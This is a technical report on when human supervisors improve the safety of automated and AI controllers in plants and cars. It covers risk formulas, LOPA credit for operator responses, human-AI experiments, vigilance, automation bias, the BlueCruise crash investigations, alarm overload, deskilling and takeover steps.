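The basic condition treats all events as equally bad and supervision as free of delay. To relax both assumptions, let *s* be the average loss from a machine error, *h* the average loss from a harmful intervention, *n* the number of decisions a year and *c* the cost of delaying each one. If there are several types of error, the designer adds up λds over the types. A supervisor is then worth having when

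λds > wh + nc

The next table uses this to compare requiring approval with allowing a veto for two kinds of decision at an imaginary plant. It assumes that the operator catches 80% of errors when approving and 50% when able to veto, that a veto causes no delay, and that harmful interventions cost €20,000 a year either way.

| | Routine valve adjustments | Restarts after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
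| Decisions a year (n) | 35,000 | 12 |
| Dangerous errors a year (λ) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Loss per error (s) | €20,000 | €10 million |
| Cost of delay per approval (c) | €10 | €5,000 |
| Yearly loss with no supervisor | €200,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Yearly loss with approval | €410,000 | €280,000 |
| Yearly loss with a veto | €120,000 | €520,000 |

For the valves, requiring approval is worse than having no supervisor, because the 35,000 short delays cost more than the errors that approval prevents. For the restarts, approval is clearly best. If harmful interventions cost the same under approval and a veto, approval is better when the extra errors it catches would have cost more than the delay. For the valves, those errors would have cost €60,000, while the delay costs €350,000. For the restarts, they would have cost €300,000, while the delay costs €60,000.

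The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that approval catches more errors than a veto. A person who approves 96 settings a day may soon start approving them without checking. If *d* for approval falls to 0.5, approval adds a delay but catches no more errors than a veto would.

The two arrangements also differ when the operator is absent or distracted, because a machine that needs approval then does nothing, while one that is only subject to a veto acts. A designer should therefore ask which outcome is safer for each decision. A restart can wait for the operator, but an emergency valve that has to open within seconds cannot, and requiring approval for it would turn every slow response into a harmful intervention.

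### Human or automatic response to a failure

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a more general calculation for deciding whether a person or an automatic device should detect a failure and respond to it. The method needs each candidate's probability of missing a real failure and of raising a false alarm, the value, positive or negative, of each right or wrong decision, and the probability that a failure is present. The designer calculates the expected value of each candidate and picks the one with the higher value.

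Let *p* be the probability of a failure at any one check. Write *M* for the probability of a miss and *F* for the probability of a false alarm, with subscripts H for the human and A for the automation. Let *S* be how much worse a miss is than a correct detection, and *R* how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing. The human has the higher expected value when

p(M_A − M_H)S > (1 − p)(F_H − F_A)R

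Suppose a human misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal checks, while the automation misses 30% and raises a false alarm on 0.1%. Suppose also that a miss causes 1,000 units of loss and a false alarm causes 10. The human is then the better choice if more than about one check in 1,050 involves a real failure. With the same error rates, the designer should therefore choose the human if one check in 100 involves a real failure, and the automation if one in 10,000 does.

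The condition λd > w is a special case of this one. It applies when the alternative to the supervisor is a system with no extra detection, which misses everything and never raises a false alarm, and when a miss and a false alarm do equal harm.

The expected-value method requires the designer to state the loss from a false alarm, which discussions of human oversight often leave out. However, its accuracy depends on its inputs, and *p* is hard to estimate for rare failures. The human's miss rate may also change with *p*, so a rate measured in a test with many faults may not apply to a plant that has one a year. Expected value may also be the wrong criterion for a company that could not survive the worst outcome.

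Many plants use both a person and an automatic device to detect failures. If each misses 10% of failures independently, both will miss 1%. But if the person looks at the plant only when the device raises an alarm, both will miss at least 10%. Process-safety engineers have detailed rules for dealing with this kind of dependence.

### Crediting an operator's response to an alarm

Chemical companies commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident will happen. The analyst starts with the yearly frequency of an initiating event, multiplies it by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed, and compares the result with a target. For example, a control loop might fail once in ten years, the operator's response to the alarm might fail one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown might fail one time in a hundred. The estimated accident frequency is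 then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

An operator with a screen and a stop button counts as an independent protection layer (IPL) only under certain conditions. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) lists them. The response must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must also be capable of preventing the accident; for example, the operator must be strong enough to close the valve. The company must train every operator who might have to respond, test them periodically, keep the data and audit all of this.

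The time limit rules out many responses. Bridges and colleagues want the response to take no more than half the time between the deviation and the accident, and the operator to have more than five minutes if all the work is in the control room or more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. The analyst adds up the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, allowing five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one, provided the operator has a troubleshooting guide.

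Suppose a rising level will flood a column 24 minutes after the alarm, and the operator has half that time, 12 minutes, to respond. Noticing the alarm takes one minute and closing the valve takes three. If the rest of the response takes five minutes, as in a simple process, the total is nine minutes and the response qualifies. In a complex process the rest takes ten minutes, which brings the total to 14, so the response fails.

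In LOPA, an operator response earns no credit if it depends on diagnosing a novel fault. This matters for learned controllers because their errors may follow no pattern that anyone has seen before. Supervision that relies on the operator to understand the AI's mistake would therefore earn no credit, though it might sometimes be useful. An operator could still earn credit for following a simple rule, such as "if the level passes this mark, shut the feed", which works even if the operator doesn't know why the AI went wrong.

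The usual probability of failure is 0.1. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the Process Safety Leadership Group treats this as the lowest value for an ordinary alarm. British industry and regulators formed the group after petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. The 0.1 figure covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve together, so a very reliable operator cannot make up for a poor sensor. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also takes 0.1 as typical for an operator in a well-designed system. It accepts a value as low as 0.01 only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk must treat the alarm and the operator as a safety instrumented system, which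 has to meet a stricter engineering standard.

According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with a hundredfold reduction. The figure of 0.1 is best understood as a convention that a site still has to justify.

Bridges and colleagues offer a calculation for this. They start from a failure probability of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for practice, fatigue, procedures and other conditions. For an operator who practises or performs the response *P* times a year, the practice factor is

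(250/P)^0.6 + 0.4 × (P/1000)²

With one practice a year the factor is about 27, which gives a failure probability of 0.022 if everything else is satisfactory. But they add a factor of 20 for written procedures that are no more than 75% accurate, which they describe as normal in the process industry. This raises the probability to 0.44, and the operator gets no credit for reducing the risk. The factors come partly from the consultancy's own data and involve a good deal of judgement. Still, the calculation suggests that a company can lose the benefit of a capable operator by failing to keep its written procedures accurate.

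They prefer to test the operators directly. Three companies gave randomly chosen operators a card describing a critical alarm and timed their responses. The operators passed all 98 tests, which covered 12 different responses. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

These are good results, but most of the responses had only five or ten tests. If operators failed a particular response 30% of the time, they would still pass five tests in a row about one time in six. The companies argue that data from similar responses can be pooled, and 98 passes together are strong evidence for a failure probability below 0.1. However, the card told the operators that there was an alarm, so the tests did not measure whether they would have noticed it. Noticing an alarm may be the hardest step for a supervisor watching an AI that seldom fails.

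### Why one person counts only once

In an example from *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, an operator opens a valve once a week with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong one, which gives 0.52 errors a year. If the same operator's response to the resulting alarm counted as a protection layer with a failure probability of 0.1, the estimate would drop to 0.052. A second alarm for the same operator, counted the same way, would lower it to 0.0052. But Bridges and colleagues point out that fatigue, illness, overload or a faulty instruction may have caused the original error and may still be present when the alarm sounds. The same cause could then defeat both alarm responses.

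The simplest rule is therefore to give no credit for an operator's response to an alarm that the same operator's error set off. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows a company some credit if a specialist analyses how the operator would discover and correct the error. Without that analysis, the estimate stays at 0.52.

Having a colleague check the work may not help much either. The Group's guidance describes checkers who assume an experienced operator has done the job correctly, and operators who take less care because they know someone will check. A checker who asks which valve to inspect may also be directed to the wrong one and confirm that it is closed.

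The same reasoning applies to a person who supervises an AI. If the AI moves a valve wrongly because a level sensor has drifted, and the operator's alarm comes from that sensor, one fault has disabled both. The designer cannot count the operator as a safeguard in that scenario, and the operator needs a separate gauge. An operator who watches the AI's decisions and also answers the high-level alarm counts as one layer of protection, so the designer cannot multiply the chances of failure for the two tasks.

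HSE has refused credit in cases like these. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives three examples: the operator depends on the control system's own sensor and alarm, uses a valve that belongs to another protective layer, or has other demands on their time, as many supervisors do.

Companies have not always followed the rules. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies of fuel tanks in detail. Most used some inappropriate or very uncertain data, and some treated dependencies inconsistently. Only one included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an input changes, and it varied only one input.

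LOPA also handles *w* separately, but the analyst can forget to include it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that an operator's response can trigger an incident if it is incorrect or late. The analyst should enter such errors as separate initiating events. If the operator's failure probability is 0.1, *d* = 0.9. If the control loop fails once in ten years, λd is 0.09, so an operator who makes one harmful intervention in ten years does slightly more harm than good when the events are equally severe. An analysis that credits the operator with a tenfold risk reduction but omits harmful interventions will always show that a supervisor lowers the risk.

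### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

Process-safety data provide little evidence about people who supervise AI. The largest body of direct comparisons comes from other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

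The differences were expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
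| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. A company that compares its assisted operators only with unassisted ones will therefore overrate the combination. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

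In one of the experiments, adding a person to the AI increased errors on one task and reduced them on another. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI misjudged 27 as fake or genuine, people alone misjudged 45, and people with the AI's advice misjudged 31, so their harmful changes outnumbered their corrections by four. In identifying birds, the AI again got 27 wrong, people alone got 19 wrong, and people with the AI's advice got only 10 wrong, so corrections outnumbered harmful changes by 17. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

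Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most had given people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included feedback on whether the answers were right. With feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.12 relative to the better of the two alone, and without it they scored −0.17. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

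This is a plausible correction, since people can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. But the evidence is thin. The intervals for both positive figures include zero, only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations, and no experiment had compared the same task with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues call for such experiments.

### From decision tasks to physical control

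About 85% of the results in the meta-analysis come from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is much more like approving a proposed valve setting than watching a machine that acts by itself. People working with an AI that is wrong in 27 out of 100 cases also see errors often, whereas a plant operator may go months without seeing one.

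Supervising a physical process differs in other ways too. A liquid level, unlike a hotel review, keeps changing while the operator thinks, so a correct intervention may come too late. The operator's action also changes the next set of readings. Accuracy scores usually count every mistake equally, although missing a runaway reaction is far worse than stopping a healthy plant. An operator can often put the plant into a safe state without knowing the right answer, which people sorting photographs cannot do. That should make some supervisors of physical systems more useful than the meta-analysis suggests.

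Putting −0.54 into a risk calculation for a chemical plant would therefore be a mistake. The pattern behind it is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the basic condition. When the machine is better than the person at the whole task, the person has few errors to correct and many correct actions to spoil. A designer can respond by giving the person only the part of the job where they are stronger or have information the machine lacks. Only three of the experiments divided the task this way in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far from statistically significant. A later section covers more direct evidence from the accident records of physical systems that already run without an operator on board.

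The findings on feedback apply to plants, but operators there see the result of the AI's actions only if they let it continue. Even then, the result may appear hours later and be mixed up with the effects of changes in weather or feedstock. If the operators at Yokkaichi had ended the 35-day run, the column would have gone back to normal operation, and they could easily have concluded that they had prevented an accident. A harmful intervention can therefore look like a success, both to the operator and in the plant's records. A company with a good simulator can replay each intervention as if the operator had not acted, which gives the operator the missing feedback and the designer an estimate of both *d* and *w*.

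## Keeping operators alert, informed and practised

Whether a supervising operator lowers the risk depends heavily on *d*, the fraction of the machine's dangerous errors that the operator corrects in time. To correct an error, the operator has to be looking, believe the evidence of a fault even if the machine indicates that all is well, and know how to put it right. An operator who manages each of these 80% of the time corrects only about half the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A remedy for one weakness may do nothing for the others. For example, a better display does not help someone who has stopped watching it, and an alert operator may still have forgotten how to run the column by hand.

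### Why people stop looking

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Later experiments with many other tasks found that this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

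Mackworth's watchers had no automation to rely on. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed steadily had become much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. They caught 33% of them on average, compared with 82% for people whose automation kept changing.

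That difference could decide whether a supervisor is worth having. If the machine makes one dangerous error a year and the supervisor makes one harmful intervention every two years, supervision does more good than harm when the supervisor catches 82% of errors, but more harm than good at 33%. Some of the people with steady automation had an unreliable routine, so high reliability alone does not explain the result. Competing work also mattered, because people whose only task was watching the systems caught malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

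All these participants saw the automation fail repeatedly, which plant operators seldom do. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore used a single failure in a 30-minute session in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one done alongside other work. People who did only the complex task caught it equally well early and late. Operators may therefore monitor best when the task takes some thought and they have no other duties, although a half-hour session is weak evidence about a twelve-hour shift.

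Professionals can also miss problems when automation fails. In a realistic simulation in 2005, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they worked without it. The nuclear crews at Halden showed no such loss, but their procedure system never failed.

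One remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. In another 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues returned the monitoring to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants' detection improved afterwards. Airport security services instead insert fictitious images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners something to find and managers a measured detection rate. A plant could do this in a simulator, but false readings on a live control panel might lead an operator to intervene harmfully.

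### Monitoring the driver's attention

Some cars instead monitor the driver. Under partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Neither driver braked or steered, and the cars' automatic braking did not activate.

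BlueCruise tracked the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. The car covered about 167 metres in the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio. During those seconds, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count.

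Two longer glances had set off alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. By the NTSB's count, he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Some of that time must have come slightly before the 30-second window, since the first alert followed at least five seconds of looking away.

The driver in the Philadelphia crash seemed to be looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, but a camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another driver, in the same position in a similar car, to look at a phone, and the driver monitor consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield. The driver in the crash was also impaired by alcohol, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as impairment and distraction, "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the automation.

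Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitor worked as designed but treated the direction of the driver's gaze as attention. Older systems measured only whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel, which reveals even less. Neither method can detect whether a driver's mind has wandered.

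Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous looking away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | A brief glance | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

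The three-second rule would have given the San Antonio driver his last alert at least two seconds sooner. But he got an alert eight seconds before the crash and spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen. Better detection would not have been enough for him, so the designer also has to decide what the car should do when a driver keeps returning to the distraction.

The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, while the US has no performance standard for them. Shepardson reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had three investigations into BlueCruise pending in the spring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked the regulator in September to act on misuse of Tesla's driving systems.

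Crash investigations cannot show how often drivers supervise successfully, and the US incident database cannot show which carmaker's drivers supervise best. Tesla filed 2,439 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total, but the NTSB thinks this is partly because Tesla's crash reporting is automatic. Ford, by contrast, learned of the two fatal crashes from a message board post and an NTSB inquiry.

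### Automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an engine caught fire and an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. 75% of the pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

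Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a prompt, despite contrary evidence. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as shutting down the wrong engine because a checklist recommended it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a pilot on autopilot may not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

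Bias, by definition, requires contrary evidence. An operator who adds steam because the column's only level sensor reads too high has been misled but shows no bias. If a second gauge gives a different reading, the same action may be biased.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence and strong when they know of it but follow the machine anyway. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system showed strong bias in Iraq in 2003, when the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. The operators had acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

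The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more prominent second gauge may help an operator who never looked at it, but it will not help one who saw it and assumed the computer was right. That operator needs to know when the computer fails and needs permission to act on doubts about it. The two cases may look the same in an accident record, so investigators have to ask what the operator noticed.

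Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check. This limit is useful because a company could otherwise blame its operators' psychology for problems caused by its own staffing.

Neither experience nor working with a colleague reliably stops people from relying too much on automation. Wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and in a 1998 study by Mosier's group the more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. Crews of two did no better than pilots working alone. People may also rely on automation too little, rejecting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake even when it outperforms them. If training only makes operators more suspicious, it may raise both *d* and the number of harmful interventions.

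### Showing what the machine is doing

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the captain disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived steeply.

The drifting sensor on the distillation column could mislead an operator in the same way, because the displayed level stays steady while the controller adds more and more steam. In both cases, it would help the operator to see how much the automation is compensating to keep things normal. To support situation awareness, a display could plot steam use against the amount the current feed should need. It could also show the controller's next move and the expected result, so that the operator has a prediction to check.

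Uncertainty is harder to display. A learned controller can attach a confidence figure to each action, but the figure may be least accurate in conditions outside the controller's training, when the operator needs it most. Tan et al. describe automation that becomes less reliable without any visible sign, so operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors. For the column, a simple warning that the feedstock or weather is outside the range of the training data may be more useful than a percentage.

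Such displays need not add to the operator's work. In 2016 Mercado and colleagues had 30 people choose between plans that software proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. As the software showed more of its reasoning and uncertainty, the participants chose better and did not report a higher workload. But they had only one recommendation to study at a time. Reading for 20 seconds about each of 96 valve adjustments a day would take an operator 32 minutes, nearly all of it on adjustments that need no action.

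*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on safety-critical systems. It argues that transparency helps an operator understand a system, but that oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene. The review maps how researchers use the word "oversight" and does not estimate how much any display improves safety.

### Do explanations help?

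An explanation tells the operator why the machine chose an output. Researchers mostly test three kinds, and for a larger steam setting on the column they might read as follows:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The high level reading contributed most to this setting |
| Counterfactual | With a level reading 2% lower, the setting would not have changed |
| Example-based | Conditions resemble those of 14 March, when a similar setting worked |

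*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI). People who received both AI advice and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that benefit came from the advice, as explanations added 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). The average person with an explanation would therefore do better than about 54% of people with advice alone, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

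Even this may be too high, because the added benefit was smaller in experiments with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in those with a high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

The experiments covered classification tasks, in which people choose from fixed answers, so the figure of 0.09 does not apply directly to a control room. Explanations may help more where people get feedback and can learn from them, as Berger and colleagues suggested. Haag excluded experiments that gave explanations only after the task, which is when a plant might use them for training.

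The drifting sensor poses a more basic problem. All three explanations in the table could accurately describe how the controller chose the setting, yet all three would falsely reassure the operator because they start from the same wrong reading. Explanations are more useful for finding faults in the controller's reasoning than in its data.

### Independent data and deliberate friction

To catch a bad sensor, the operator needs to check its reading against the separate gauge that the process-safety rules already require, preferably one of a different type. An automatic comparison can remove the need to keep checking by raising an alarm when the two readings differ, but this adds one more alarm.

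Friction means making the operator stop and think before accepting a machine's output. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two tools that do this. A reflection machine questions the operator about the reasons for a decision, and a defeater presents a reason to doubt the recommendation. On the column, the software might ask which reading, besides the level, supports adding steam. An operator who tried to answer would probably find the bad sensor.

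*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends friction at strategic points. It discusses software agents, whose users get so many permission requests that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. A question on every valve adjustment would soon have the same effect, and operators would learn which answer dismissed it. At 30 seconds each, 96 questions a day would take 48 minutes.

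Friction suits infrequent decisions that can wait, such as restarting a plant, but not an emergency stop. A designer could limit it to proposals that look unusual, but this would miss errors that look ordinary, such as a normal-sized adjustment based on a wrong reading.

### Alarm overload

Alarms are an old form of transparency, and they show how extra information can add to the operator's work. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They had no time to work out that a valve the control system showed as open was shut, and that liquid was still flowing into a vessel that could not empty.

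According to guidance from EEMUA, a British association of companies that run industrial plants, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal running, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset should be manageable. At Milford Haven, alarms came at about 25 a minute.

False alarms are a separate problem, made worse by the rarity of real faults. The automatic detector from the previous section misses 30% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal checks. If one check in 10,000 involves a real failure, 10,000 checks produce on average 0.7 true alarms and 10 false ones, or about 14 false alarms for every true one. Operators may reasonably learn to expect a false alarm, and will then respond to a true one more slowly or not at all.

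A company can remove alarms that require no action, rank the rest and group those that follow from a single fault. If software suppresses alarms, however, operators may come to look only where it directs them. They should therefore be able to call up the suppressed alarms, and the software should never suppress alarms that protect against the worst accidents.

### Losing the skill to intervene

Some of the best measurements of lost skill come from pilots. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. This suggests that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice, although the experiment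 compared different groups of pilots and did not follow the same people over time.

Operators may lose some mental skills before they lose hand control. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that the column's operators may remember how to move the valves but lose the ability to judge which one to move.

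The clearest warning about AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the video image. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

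The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients, the doctors' workload or something else at the centres may also have changed. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study provides little evidence about trainees. It also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change of habit, such as waiting for the software to mark something. A change of habit might be quicker to reverse, but growths are missed in either case.

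### What practice costs

The direct remedy is to turn the automation off now and then. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. A plant can do the same at quiet times, though it would lose some efficiency. If four crews at Yokkaichi each ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the AI would be off for 32 of about 730 hours, and the steam saving would fall from 40% to about 38%. This assumes the operators would still run the column as well as they did before the AI was introduced.

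Bridges and colleagues use a formula that gives a rough estimate of the benefit of practice. If all other conditions are good, practising a response once a month instead of once a year reduces an operator's estimated probability of failure from 0.022 to about 0.005. On those figures, giving up two percentage points of the steam saving for practice seems reasonable, but the losses from practice would be far greater in a process where a small error spoils a whole batch.

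Live practice is also limited because it normally takes place when nothing is wrong, so it maintains skill in routine control but not in diagnosis, where the 747 pilots had more trouble. Simulator drills can include faults, even ones too dangerous to create in a real plant. A company that trained its controller on a simulator already has much of what it needs for these drills. Some drills should begin with the AI behaving plausibly but wrongly, without anyone warning the operator. Others should contain no fault, so that operators don't learn to expect one every time.

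Rotating operators helps them maintain attention and skill. Those who move between an AI-controlled unit and one they run by hand stay in practice, and those who swap every half-hour avoid the worst of the vigilance decrement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining rotation with training to recognise fatigue. But each change takes staff time, and the person taking over has to find out what has been happening. If a fault develops slowly across several half-hour watches, no single operator might see all of it.

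### Designing a job that someone can do

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A good display mainly helps with knowledge, so an exhausted operator still lacks control over their own actions however clear the screen is.

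Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to supervise an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a way to contribute meaningfully to the work and contact with other overseers. The researchers relate these wishes to a model of good work that includes stimulation, mastery, agency, relationships and tolerable demands.

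Grading for 20 minutes is very different from working a night shift in a control room, and the workshops did not measure whether a better job leads people to catch more errors. But the same arithmetic applies in both settings, so a company that wants an overseer to check 82 decisions properly, at two minutes each, has to provide 164 minutes. If it provides only 20, it is in effect choosing to leave most of the decisions unchecked, and it should at least decide which ones to skip.

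Operators also need clear authority to stop the AI. A company can tell them in advance which conditions justify stopping it without permission, to avoid phone calls to a manager like those at Yokkaichi. It can also review needless stops without punishing anyone for them. These policies will cause some unnecessary stops, which are usually acceptable in a plant with a safe fallback state but could be dangerous in a moving car.

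### Signs that supervision has become nominal

None of these signs proves that an operator is ineffective. An operator may approve nearly everything because the machine is nearly always right. But a company that sees several of these signs together should test its operators' supervision or stop counting it as a safeguard.

- Operators approve proposals faster than anyone could read them, and the approval rate stays the same when the proposals are worse.
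- The company knows how often operators log in or look at the screen, but not what share of test faults they catch.
- Every reading the operator can consult comes from a sensor that the AI also uses.
- Operators silence alarms without doing anything else, or cannot name the action that a particular alarm requires.
- An operator who wants to stop the machine first asks a manager, and the company investigates stops but never failures to stop.
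- Nobody on the current shift has run the process by hand in the past year, and the written procedure describes equipment that has since changed.
- The overseer has other duties that fill most of the shift, or more decisions to check than the time allows.
- After an incident, the report blames the operator for not noticing, and the job stays the same.

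## Handing control back to a person

Even an alert and practised operator needs time, called the takeover time, to resume control after a request. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the machine reaches its limit. If the takeover time is longer than the budget, nobody is in control at that moment.

Most of the evidence comes from research on cars with conditional automation (Level 3). Such a car drives itself on certain roads, and the driver can read or watch a film but has to resume driving when alerted. With partially automated (Level 2) systems such as BlueCruise, the driver should already be watching the road.

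### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway towards roadworks that it cannot handle.

| Step | At the roadworks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects its limit | The car finds the roadworks on its map | The map is out of date, and the car learns of the roadworks only when its camera picks up the cones |
| It alerts the driver | A chime sounds and a light flashes | The driver sees no reason for the alert and ignores it |
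| The driver stops the other activity | The driver puts down a tablet | The driver finishes the page first |
| The driver rebuilds awareness | The driver looks at the road and mirrors | The driver sees the cones but misses a lorry in the next lane |
| The driver decides | The driver picks a gap to move into | The gap is too small |
| The driver acts | The driver steers and brakes | The driver brakes too hard |
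| The driver stabilises the car | The car settles in the new lane at a suitable speed | The car swerves |

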